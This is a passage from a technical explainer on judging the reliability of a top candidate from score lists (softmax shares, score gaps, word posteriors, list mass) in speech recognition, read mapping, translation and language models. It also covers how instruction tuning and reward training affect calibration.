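Errors in the posteriors can also make a single threshold unsuitable. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) describe a two-class task in which the estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for the other. Any single threshold then accepts too much of the first class or too little of the second. A separate threshold for each class can fix this. They tested this on satellite-style images of farmland, using two classifiers that each sorted 5,820 test pixels into five kinds of ground, such as potatoes or bare soil. At the same rejection rate, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. But they chose the thresholds on the test pixels, and five thresholds will nearly always fit a given set of pixels better than one, so the size of the gain is doubtful. Amazon's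 SAGE applies the same idea with its many separate thresholds.

### Wrong candidates as noise

The signal-and-noise argument applies even if the scores aren't probabilities. A wrong candidate fits the input only by accident. If there are many wrong candidates, their scores tend to bunch together, and the best of them usually has another close behind. The right candidate fits for a reason, so its score can be well above the bunch. A candidate far ahead of the rest is therefore unlikely to be a wrong one that happened to fit well. The runner-up's score roughly measures how well a wrong candidate can do on this input, which the top score alone can't show.

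We can put numbers on this with a simple model of the noise. Suppose every candidate is wrong, and their scores are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which high scores become rarer at a constant rate. The gap g between the best and second-best scores then follows the same distribution:

P(gap > g) = exp(−g)

With any number of candidates, a gap of 2.3 or more would come up by chance 10% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 or more 1% of the time.

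The chance that the leader is wrong depends not only on that 1% but also on how often the right answer is in the list. Suppose the right answer is there for 800 of 1,000 inputs, and leads by at least 4.6 in half of those. Then 400 large gaps come from right answers and about 2 from chance, so an output with a large gap is almost always correct. But if the right answer is there for only 10 of the 1,000, then 5 large gaps come from right answers and about 10 from chance, so about two thirds of the outputs with large gaps are wrong.

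DNA sequencing relies on this reasoning. Sequencing machines produce short fragments called reads, and an alignment program looks for the position in a reference genome that each read came from. The program gives a candidate position a higher score when more letters match. It also reports a mapping quality, defined as −10 log₁₀ of the estimated probability that the chosen position is wrong, so a quality of 30 means an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of error. *A tandem simulation framework for predicting mapping quality* explains that a high alignment score doesn't imply high mapping quality. For example, a read that matches two positions perfectly has the best possible score but only a 50% chance of being placed correctly.

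Edgar (2020), in *URMAP, an ultra-fast read mapper*, computes mapping quality from the best score T, the second-best score S and the read length Q:

mapping quality = (T − S) × (T / Q)²

For a read of 150 letters with a perfect score of 150 and a runner-up at 120, the quality is 30. If the best score is only 75 and the runner-up is at 45, the gap is still 30, but the quality falls to 7.5, which means an error chance of about 18%. The squared factor makes the quality depend on the absolute level of the best score, which a softmax over the list would discard. Edgar's program may stop as soon as it finds a good match, so when it has found only one position, it assumes that a runner-up with half the score exists. He says he knows of no justification for the formula beyond its empirical success and some intuition.

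*Minimap2* (2017), a widely used alignment program, instead calculates mapping quality from the ratio of the second-best score to the best, and lowers the quality when the match is based on fewer than ten short matching stretches. *AlignerBoost* takes a Bayesian approach, dividing each position's probability by the total for all the candidate positions, which is the same calculation as a softmax over their log-probabilities. *Short-read aligner performance in germline variant identification* reports that reads with higher mapping quality are more likely to be in the right place, but that the values are unreliable as error probabilities. Mapping quality therefore discriminates between right and wrong positions but is poorly calibrated.

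DNA reads suit the argument better than text does. Each read comes from one place in the genome, and most other places are unrelated to it. In text, the candidates from a beam search are often near copies of each other because they extend the same partial outputs. A correct transcript can score only slightly higher than a runner-up that differs by one short word. The scores of such candidates are far from independent, so the exponential formula can't be applied to them directly.

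### What the arguments take for granted

Both arguments rest on premises that may fail for a given system.

The Bayesian argument requires the model's probabilities to match real frequencies fully, and those of modern neural networks often don't. The signal-and-noise argument doesn't require a full match, but it does require the noise to be about equally large for every input. Otherwise a gap of 2.3 could be unusually large for one recording and ordinary for another.

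The right answer also has to be in the list, and the search must not have distorted the scores that it compares. (Picking the highest of several noisy scores, for instance, tends to pick one that is too high.) If the other premises hold, then

chance that the top candidate is right = chance that the right answer is in the list × top share

If the top share is 0.87 and the list has a 60% chance of containing the right answer, the top transcript is right only about 52% of the time. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives an extreme case for classifiers whose inputs may belong to none of the known classes. Chow's rule, applied to the known classes alone, can accept every input when the best rule would reject them all, or the reverse. For spoken dialogue systems, Williams and Balakrishnan (2009), in *Estimating probability of correctness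 for ASR N-Best lists*, train a regression model that gives a probability to each item on the list and another to the possibility that the correct answer isn't on it.

These two premises are in some tension. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the chance that the answer is in the list would be the list mass, which is 0.348 in the three-transcript example. Multiplying it by the top share gives 0.30, the top transcript's original probability, so an engineer who fully trusted the model would use 0.30 without normalising. Normalising makes sense if the model is better at comparing candidates than at judging how much probability belongs outside the list, or if much of the outside probability goes to harmless variants of the same answer. Bayes' rule doesn't imply either condition, though either may well hold.

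Finally, if one candidate is right, the others have to be wrong. This is nearly always true in speech recognition, since the speaker said one thing, but two translations of a sentence can both be good.

### Why a flat list is a separate matter

Even if every premise holds, a flat list of scores doesn't always mean the top candidate is probably wrong, though people often treat "flat means wrong" as part of the same claim as "peaked means right". The chance of error for a flat list depends on the number of candidates. With two candidates, the top share can't fall below 0.5, so the flattest possible list means even odds. With five equal candidates, each has an 80% chance of being wrong.

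The two halves also fail for different reasons. Suppose a translation system returns these candidates, with made-up shares:

| Candidate | Share |
|---|---|
| The shop closes at six | 0.35 |
| The store closes at six | 0.33 |
| The shop shuts at six | 0.30 |
| The shop closes at ten | 0.02 |

The top share is only 0.35 and the margin is 0.02, but the first three candidates mean the same thing, so the top translation has a 98% chance of being acceptable if the shares are otherwise accurate. In general, when other candidates are equivalent to the top one, its chance of being right is its own share plus theirs, which can't be less than the top share. A top share of 0.9 therefore still means at least a 90% chance of being right, while a top share of 0.35 could mean anything from 35% to 100%.

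When the candidates aren't genuine rivals, a peaked list is still evidence that the top one is correct, while a flat list is only weak evidence that it is wrong. But if the right answer is missing from the list, the top candidate's chance of being correct is lower than its share. A peaked list is then misleading, and a flat list, if anything, overstates that chance.

The signal-and-noise argument has the same weakness. The lead could be small because none of the candidates is right, or because several fit the input equally well.

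### How speech recognition came to use the method

Speech recognisers in the 1990s chose the transcript y with the highest P(x | y) × P(y) for a recording x. An acoustic model supplied the first factor and a language model the second. The recognisers didn't divide by P(x), because it is the same for every transcript of a recording and doesn't affect which one scores highest. But without that division, the raw scores were useless as a measure of confidence. For a long recording, P(x | y) is tiny whether the transcript is right or wrong, and it varies with the length of the clip, the microphone and the background noise. A log score of −5,000 could belong to a perfect transcript of one clip and a very poor transcript of another.

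P(x) is the sum of P(x | y) × P(y) over all possible word sequences. A recogniser cannot add up that many terms, but it can add up the ones in its candidate list. Dividing each candidate's term by this partial sum gives the candidate's share, which is the softmax over the list. Rueber (1997), in *Obtaining confidence measures from sentence probabilities*, was among the early researchers to propose getting confidence from an N-best list in this way. The confidence for a single word is the sum of the shares of all the candidates that contain it. Tan, Gu and Thomas (2001), in *Word Level Confidence Measures Using N-Best Sub-Hypotheses Likelihood Ratio*, trace this formula to work by Weintraub in the mid-1990s.

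Here is how it works on a made-up list for a caller asking about trains.

| Candidate | Share |
|---|---|
| leave at five today | 0.40 |
| leave at nine today | 0.35 |
| leave by nine today | 0.15 |
| leave at nine Tuesday | 0.10 |

In the top transcript, "leave" has a confidence of 1.0, "at" 0.85, "five" 0.40 and "today" 0.90. The transcript's top share of 0.40 shows only that something in it may be wrong. The word confidences suggest that the error is "five", because the rival word "nine" has a higher total of 0.60.

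Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues (2001) tested this approach at length in *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*. They computed word posteriors on both N-best lists and word graphs. A word graph is a network in which each link is a word with a start and end time, and each complete path is a possible transcript. It can hold far more candidates than a list. For example, ten positions with three alternative words each need only 30 links but give 59,049 transcripts.

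Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues used the forward–backward algorithm to add up so many paths. A forward pass computes the total probability of all paths from the start to each point in the graph, and a backward pass computes the total for all paths from each point to the end. Multiplying the forward total at a link's start, the link's own probability and the backward total at its end gives the combined probability of every transcript that uses the link. Dividing this by the total for the whole graph gives the link's posterior. The same word often appears on several links whose start and end times differ by a few hundredths of a second, which splits its probability between them, so the researchers combined the posteriors of overlapping copies.

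Speech recognition researchers also had to scale down the acoustic scores. An acoustic model typically scores about a hundred short slices of sound per second and multiplies the results as if each slice were new evidence. Because neighbouring slices are very similar, the model counts much of the same evidence many times, which makes the differences between candidates far too large. If two transcripts differ by 30 in acoustic log-probability and are otherwise equal, the softmax gives the weaker one a share of about 1 in 10 trillion. Dividing the acoustic scores by 15 reduces the difference to 2 and raises that share to 0.12. Without scaling, one candidate would take almost all the probability in nearly every list, and the posteriors would carry little information. The scaling works like a temperature on the acoustic score, and the need for it shows that the recogniser's own probabilities did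 not match real frequencies.

The tests used five corpora in three languages: Dutch enquiries about train timetables, spontaneous German conversations from the Verbmobil project, English business news with vocabularies of 20,000 and 64,000 words (counted as two corpora), and English broadcast news. The system tagged each recognised word as correct or incorrect by comparing the word's confidence with a threshold. The confidence error rate is the fraction of words that get the wrong tag. The baseline tags every word as correct, so its error rate is the fraction of recognised words that are wrong.

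Posteriors from word graphs did better than every other measure in the comparison and cut the confidence error rate by 19% to 35% relative to the baseline. If 20 of every 100 recognised words are wrong, the baseline makes 20 tagging mistakes and the posteriors would make between 13 and 16, some of them now correct words tagged as wrong. *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (Wessel, Macherey and Ney, 1999) had earlier found the same order of methods on three corpora. Posteriors from word graphs beat those from N-best lists, and both clearly beat two measures that don't use probabilities: how stable a word is when the recogniser's settings change, and how many competing words the graph contains at that moment.

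The Bayesian argument suits speech recognition well. The speaker said one word at each moment, so at most one of the candidate words can be right, and a large word graph is more likely than a short list to contain it. However, a word that appears in every candidate transcription gets a confidence of 1.0, whether it is right or wrong. If the caller in the example had said "arrive at nine today", the recogniser would still give "leave" a confidence of 1.0, because every transcription in the list contains it.

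Tan and colleagues worked with lists of about 20 candidates, where full agreement is more common than in a large graph. They found that words with a very high share were usually correct, but that lower shares were less reliable because so few candidates contributed to them. Their system therefore uses the share only to separate words that have rivals in the list from words that don't. For a word without rivals, the system also uses evidence from outside the list, checking how well the word's sound fits compared with the best-scoring sounds in the recogniser at each moment. For a word with rivals, it uses the gap between the top candidate and the best alternative without that word, divided by duration.

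On average over five tasks, a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of the correct words caught 64% of the incorrect ones. The combined system's confidence correlated at 0.47 with whether a word was correct, compared with 0.20 for the N-best share alone. The share helped with connected words but was almost useless for words spoken on their own, such as a name chosen from a list of 32. In that case each candidate is a different word, so no word can gain support from appearing in several candidates.

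The method soon spread to translation. Ueffing, Macherey and Ney (2003), in *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, computed word posteriors from N-best lists and word graphs for translated appointment dialogues and technical manuals. Treating candidates as rivals is less justified in translation, since a word can have a low posterior simply because the other candidates use a synonym.

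## Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right

The Bayesian argument for trusting a top share of 0.87 works only if the model's probabilities match how often its outputs are correct. In the speech recognisers of the 1990s, they matched poorly. There is a good argument that the way language models are trained should make their probabilities match better. But it covers only the first stage of training, and most models in use have gone through later stages too.

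### Why predicting the next token could give accurate probabilities

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so its total loss on an answer is the answer's negative log-probability.

This loss penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Now multiply the favourite's probability by a factor s on all these questions, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to one. The average loss changes by

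change in loss = −0.6 × log(s) + log(0.7s + 0.3)

The average loss is lowest when s is about 0.64, which lowers the favourite's probability to exactly 0.6 and the loss by 0.023. If no adjustment of this kind can lower a model's loss, the model is already calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar rescaling to argue that calibration is a natural result of ordinary pretraining. It also reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

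In practice, the model may not learn these adjustments during training. The model writes one token at a time, so it can lower an answer's probability only by lowering the probabilities of the tokens that lead to it, starting with the first. To do that, it needs some information about its likely answer before it has written any of it.

Long outputs are a further difficulty because a model is trained to predict each token from real text, but once deployed it continues its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which the entropy of the next-token probabilities matched the loss early in the output but rose as the generated text got longer. Accurate token probabilities in training therefore don't guarantee accurate probabilities for whole outputs.

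A model can predict its training text very well and still be wrong. If most of that text repeats a popular misconception, the model can give the misconception a high probability.

### An early test on translation models

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, checked the next-token probabilities of six published translation systems. They gave each system the correct preceding words, so none of the errors came from a system continuing its own mistakes. The expected calibration error (ECE), computed over the whole vocabulary, still ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. Five of the six systems were overconfident. In its most confident bin, the English–Vietnamese system had an average confidence of 0.98 but was right only 82% of the time.

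The end-of-sentence token was the worst calibrated. When one English–German system predicted it with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time. Kumar and Sarawagi suggest that the systems had no reliable signal of how much of the source sentence they had already translated.

Errors in the end token's probability affect a candidate list because every finished candidate includes an end token. If a candidate stops too early and its end token gets a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.60, the candidate's log-probability is 0.43 too high. In a list of two candidates that should have equal shares, this would raise its share from 0.50 to 0.61.

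Small errors in token probabilities can also change which candidate ranks first. In an example from the paper, the right output is "That's awesome", but the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, and "It's" 0.4 instead of 0.3. The second-token probabilities are calibrated, with 0.6 for "awesome" after "That's" and 0.91 for "ok" after "It's". "It's ok" therefore ranks first by 0.364 to 0.360, whereas accurate first-token probabilities would have put "That's awesome" ahead by 0.42 to 0.27. Correcting the token probabilities, partly based on how much of the source the system had covered, raised translation quality by up to 0.4 BLEU points.

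Most of these systems used recurrent networks, which developers have since largely abandoned. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that large base language models are usually well calibrated for the next token. They think this is partly because language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue after the loss has started to rise.

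### From tokens to answers

If a model's token probabilities are calibrated, so are its probabilities for multiple-choice answers, because each answer is a single token. The answer to an open question can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each wording has its own probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning.

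For each question, they draw 50 responses at a sampling temperature of 1, so that the draws follow the model's own probabilities. In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from each response. For other questions, a second language model reduces each response to a short answer and decides which short answers mean the same thing. The confidence is the share of the largest group. If 35 responses say Paris, 10 say Rome and 5 say Berlin, the confidence is 0.70. The model counts as correct if the largest group matches the reference answer. With enough samples, the confidence approaches

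confidence = the largest value, over all groups k, of Σ P(y | x) for every string y in group k

The total probability of an answer differs from a top share because it includes every wording of the answer and isn't divided by the list's total probability. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to all the Paris answers together, and its beam search returns "Paris" (0.30), "Rome" (0.20) and "It's Paris" (0.15). The top share is 0.30 / 0.65, or 0.46, which is too low if the chance that Paris is correct is exactly 0.70. The experiment therefore tests whether the model's probabilities are accurate, which the Bayesian argument depends on, but not whether the shares in a short list are accurate.

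The proposed explanation for why grouped answers might be calibrated has three steps, and only one has been fully proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that group confidences are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment like the one from 0.7 to 0.6 can lower the average loss. The adjustment can depend on the confidence level but must be the same for all questions at that level.

They then assume that pretraining has already found every such improvement that the model can easily learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption.

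It remains to say when an adjustment is easy to learn. Suppose the model should multiply the probability of the largest group by s. Let g(v) be the chance that an answer continuing with token v will end up in that group. The new probability of v is then proportional to

old probability of v × [s × g(v) + 1 − g(v)]

If s is again 0.64 and an answer starting with "Paris" always ends up in the largest group, g is 1 and the multiplier is 0.64. If an answer starting with "It's" ends up there 70% of the time, its multiplier is 0.75. The multiplier for "Rome" remains 1. The calculation is simple if g is available to the model, but much harder otherwise. The explanation therefore predicts good calibration when a base model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The model need not be able to identify the right answer.

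Chain-of-thought answers should often break this condition, because the model can't predict its final answer until it has written out its reasoning. The explanation doesn't cover models trained on rewards, since they are no longer trained to minimise the log loss.

The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, with up to 10,000 questions from each. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration differed little with answer style or model size, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

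Many instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, were miscalibrated and usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B that had gone through different amounts of this training, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

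With chain-of-thought, base models were underconfident in mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often had only a small lead over the others. An answer that only 20 of 50 solutions agreed on could still be very reliable. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

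To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five base models to predict the distribution of that model's answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted well. But the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of the poor results came from chain-of-thought, which could harm calibration in other ways.

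### How later training sharpens the probabilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a kind of question, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with a 40% chance. If it produces them in those proportions, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always produces A, its average reward is 0.60.

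The reward therefore favours always answering A. Individual responses become more accurate, but the most common answer was already A and is still right 60% of the time. The model's confidence in A rises from 0.6 to 1.0, although 0.6 would have minimised the log loss.

DPO can have a similar effect because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected response widens. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a published checkpoint for each training stage. They asked 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table counts answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

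| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Error rate among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 63 answers | 4% |
| Example responses | 13.3% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 852 | 13% |

After instruction tuning, confident errors became more than 13 times as common and confident correct answers almost four times as common, so the error rate among confident answers roughly tripled. A calibrated model's rate would have stayed below 5%, as the base model's did. These figures deserve some caution because instruction tuning raised accuracy in some of the paper's results for related Llama models and lowered it in others.

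Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner comparison. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on exam questions from 57 subjects, before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8%, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat format raised accuracy to 72.9% and the ECE to 0.220. The combined effect of tuning and the chat format varied widely between models, with the ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

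*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models and applied a softmax to the permitted answers, which is the same calculation as a top share. The result was often close to 1 in instruction-tuned models. A share of 0.99 from such a model is weak evidence that its answer is correct, because the model gives similar shares to many of its wrong answers.

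Training on examples doesn't always harm calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models in two ways. The table shows the largest model's results on commonsense questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 80.5% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers to 500 questions | 81.3% | 6.0% |
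| Verifiable rewards | 83.8% | 14.8% |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that basis, average confidence was about 97% at the start, 87% after training on correct answers and 99% after training on rewards. The reward-trained model's ECE fell only because its accuracy rose. The starting models had apparently already gone through post-training, so they had overconfidence to correct. The log loss also acted directly on the answer probabilities that the researchers later measured. Both facts may explain why training on examples helped here but not in Tülu 3, where the examples covered many other tasks.

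A reasoning model has usually stated its conclusion before it writes its final answer, so the last token mostly copies that conclusion. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that this token's probability therefore carries little information about whether the conclusion is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an extreme case, an eight-billion-parameter model in which a higher answer log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning switched off but an error with it switched on. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECE values above 0.3 on competition mathematics in every model it tested, and confidence rose further during training on verifiable rewards.

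### Agreement between samples in current models

Counting how often sampled answers agree avoids the final-token problem, but it doesn't reliably restore calibration. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models and grouped them by meaning. The table shows results for short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions about people and things, many of them obscure (PopQA).

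| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | PopQA accuracy | PopQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.20 | 40% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 51% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.18 | 51% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.36 | 41% | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.52 | 39% | 0.48 |

On SimpleQA, Claude's largest group held 83.5% of the answers on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. The choice of questions could explain some of this gap. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models, and choosing questions that models get wrong lowers accuracy at any level of confidence. But the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated on SimpleQA, which suggests that the choice of questions isn't the whole explanation.

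Small samples also inflate the largest group's share. If two answers are equally likely, the larger group averages 62% of ten samples and 56% of fifty, instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues correct for this by choosing the answer with half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This lowered the ECE for every combination of model and dataset, but by at most 0.02, so sampling bias explains very little of the overconfidence.

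*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for agreement. Across 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions, agreement tracked correctness well, even in instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The questions had multiple-choice or numerical answers, and for multiple choice the model judged each option separately as right or wrong. The summary measure was also a correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if every confidence is 20 points too high, so the two studies can both be right.

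Müller and colleagues also found differences between developers' models. Probabilities over answer options collapsed onto one option in the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Yet Yaldiz and colleagues found confidences close to 1 in the smaller Qwen3 models they tested, so knowing who developed a model is not a reliable substitute for testing it.

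The order of training stages may also matter. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured agreement among ten answers to trivia questions. A model trained on examples and then with reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.146 for its base model. This improvement is small and comes from a single pair of models. Using only one of the two stages made calibration worse.

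### Fitting a temperature

Engineers can also try to correct the shares without retraining the model. The usual method is temperature scaling, which sets the temperature T using labelled examples held out from training. In chat systems, however, people usually set the sampling temperature by hand, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes.

To fit T, an engineer collects candidate lists in which the right candidate is known and minimises the average of

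loss = −log(share of the right candidate at temperature T)

Setting the slope to zero shows that, at the best T, the average score of the right candidates equals the average score expected from the shares, which is Σ shareᵢ × sᵢ for one list. A single value of T can make these two averages equal, but it cannot correct separate errors for different inputs.

Suppose every list has two candidates whose scores differ by 3, so the top share is 0.95, but the top candidate is right only 80% of the time. The fitted T is 2.16, which lowers the top share to 0.80. Now suppose half of the inputs are everyday phrases, where the top candidate is right 95% of the time, and half are spoken account numbers, where it is right 65% of the time. The fitted T and the top share are still 2.16 and 0.80 for every list. The overall ECE is zero, although the top share is 15 points too low for phrases and 15 points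 too high for account numbers.

The repair would also fail if callers started giving mostly account numbers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others, so each dataset needs its own. In the example, a temperature of 1.02 for phrases and 4.85 for numbers would be right for both groups, but the engineer would have to know the groups in advance and label enough examples of each. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) uses multicalibration, a more flexible method that adjusts confidence for several groups at once and allows them to overlap.

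If a list doesn't contain the right answer, it has no right candidate to put in the loss. The engineer can instead fit the top share to a label that records whether the top candidate was right. But if the top candidate in two-candidate lists is right only 40% of the time, the temperature T grows without limit and the top share approaches 0.5, the lowest value it can take.

A single label per example can also hide real disagreement among annotators. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures on single labels, then compared the models with the full spread of annotators' answers. A gap remained in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though the models were small (at most 340 million parameters). Translation and summarisation may have the same problem, since an acceptable output can be counted as an error if it differs from the only reference.

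A list temperature can't change the order of the candidates either. In Kumar and Sarawagi's example, "It's ok" would stay ahead of "That's awesome" at any temperature. A token-level temperature can reorder whole sequences, as it did with "ice cream" and "I scream", but *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) stresses that this temperature only flattens or sharpens the model's existing preferences at each step.

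Müller and colleagues warn that rescaling can't restore differences that later training has erased. Before concluding that this has happened, an engineer should look at the score gaps instead of the rounded shares. Two-candidate lists with gaps of 9.2 and 13.8 have top shares of 0.9999 and 0.999999, which both look like certainty. At T = 5, the shares become 0.86 and 0.94. If outputs with the larger gap are correct more often, the model has kept some useful information, which a fitted temperature can make visible.

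## When the search misses the right answer or favours a wrong one

In the three-transcript example, the top candidate's probability of 0.30 becomes a share of 0.87 because the softmax rescales the listed candidates' total probability from 0.35 to 1. The share is therefore misleading if the search missed the right transcript or ranked a wrong one first.

### How much probability a list leaves out

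The total probability of a candidate list varies greatly between tasks. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared models of the same design for translation and for grammar correction, where a sentence has fewer acceptable outputs. On average, the grammar model gave 40% of its probability to its most probable correction. On one grammar test set, ten candidates held more than half of the probability for about three quarters of the sentences. In translation, only a tiny fraction of sentences reached that level, even with 1,000 candidates.

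Poor searching doesn't explain the low probability mass in translation. Stahlberg and colleagues also ran a slow search that always finds the n most probable outputs. With 100 candidates, its lists held almost the same total probability as beam search's, differing by less than 0.001 in every set-up but one. The number of acceptable outputs matters more. The lists tended to hold less probability for English–German sentences whose human translations differed more from each other (a rank correlation of −0.53).

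An earlier experiment showed how thinly translation models spread their probability. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, drew 10,000 random translations of each sentence from an English–French model. Together, these translations covered only 24.9% of the model's probability on average. Beam search covered 14.6% with 5 candidates and 22.4% with 200.

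To check whether the list mass was accurate, Ott and colleagues grouped sentences by the mass of their 200-candidate lists and counted how often the list contained the human translation. The two figures matched closely, so the mass was a good estimate of the chance that the list contained the translator's exact wording. This is close to what an engineer needs in speech recognition, where only one transcript is right, but requiring an exact match is far too strict for translation. On 500 test sentences, lists of five candidates covered just 4.7% of the probability. Yet professional translators compared the model's English–French output with human translations and rated the model's output better for 46% of sentences and equal for another 12%.

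Word posteriors in speech recognition have the same problem. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* explains that they tend to overestimate word accuracy because they are computed over only a subset of the possible transcripts. *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the usual explanation for overconfident posteriors from word graphs is the graphs' limited size.

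### Adding an "anything else" entry

The obvious fix is to add an entry for "anything else" and give it the remaining probability, 1 − 0.348 = 0.652 in the example. The total is then 1, so normalising changes nothing and the top candidate's share returns to its original 0.30.

An engineer can also count only a fraction r of the remaining probability. With p₁ as the top candidate's probability and m as the list mass,

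confidence = p₁ / [m + r × (1 − m)]

Setting r to 0 gives the ordinary share of 0.87, while 0.2 gives 0.63 and 1 gives 0.30. The best value depends on how much of the missing probability belongs to competing answers rather than harmless rewordings, so the engineer would have to fit r on labelled outputs.

The remaining probability can also serve as a measure of doubt. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) shows that the calculation must include the probability of the end-of-sequence token. In its example, a model is asked where St Peter's Basilica is. The model starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either stops (0.6) or adds "city" (0.4) and stops. The complete answer "vatican" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for all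 other answers. Without the end token, "vatican" would get 0.8 and the two answers would add up to 1.12, because the 0.8 already includes "vatican city". Averaging by length would also distort the total.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the measure on 500 trivia questions with a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. It distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as an entropy score, even with a single sample. A version with length averaging and no end token did worst of all the methods and got much worse with more samples. The measure also doesn't capture uncertainty about which of the listed answers is right, an obvious gap that they acknowledge. If two rival answers have probabilities of 0.49 each, only 0.02 is left for anything else, even though the model is evenly split between them.

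The top candidate's own probability is low both when the list has a strong rival and when much of the probability lies outside the list. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, used the probability of the greedy output as a confidence score for six language models on three sets of questions. The score's average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of five entropy methods, each of which needed ten sampled answers. They didn't test the top candidate's normalised share of a beam list, so the result doesn't settle whether normalising helps or hurts.

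The results were much weaker for longer answers. When a language model judged correctness, the AUROC of the greedy output's probability was 0.70 to 0.73 for short phrases but 0.56 to 0.65 for full sentences. The entropy methods also did worse on full sentences.

The "anything else" entry works poorly for long outputs because their probability is spread over so many strings. If every token of the top output has a probability of 0.9, the whole output has a probability of 0.59 at 5 tokens, 0.12 at 20 and 0.00003 at 100. At 100 tokens, "anything else" therefore gets nearly all the probability, whether or not the top output is correct. Much of that probability may belong to rewordings of the same answer, and an engineer can count these properly only by merging outputs with the same meaning.

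Lists of random samples need a different repair if the system doesn't reveal its probabilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed:

estimated coverage = 1 − (answers seen exactly once / number of samples)

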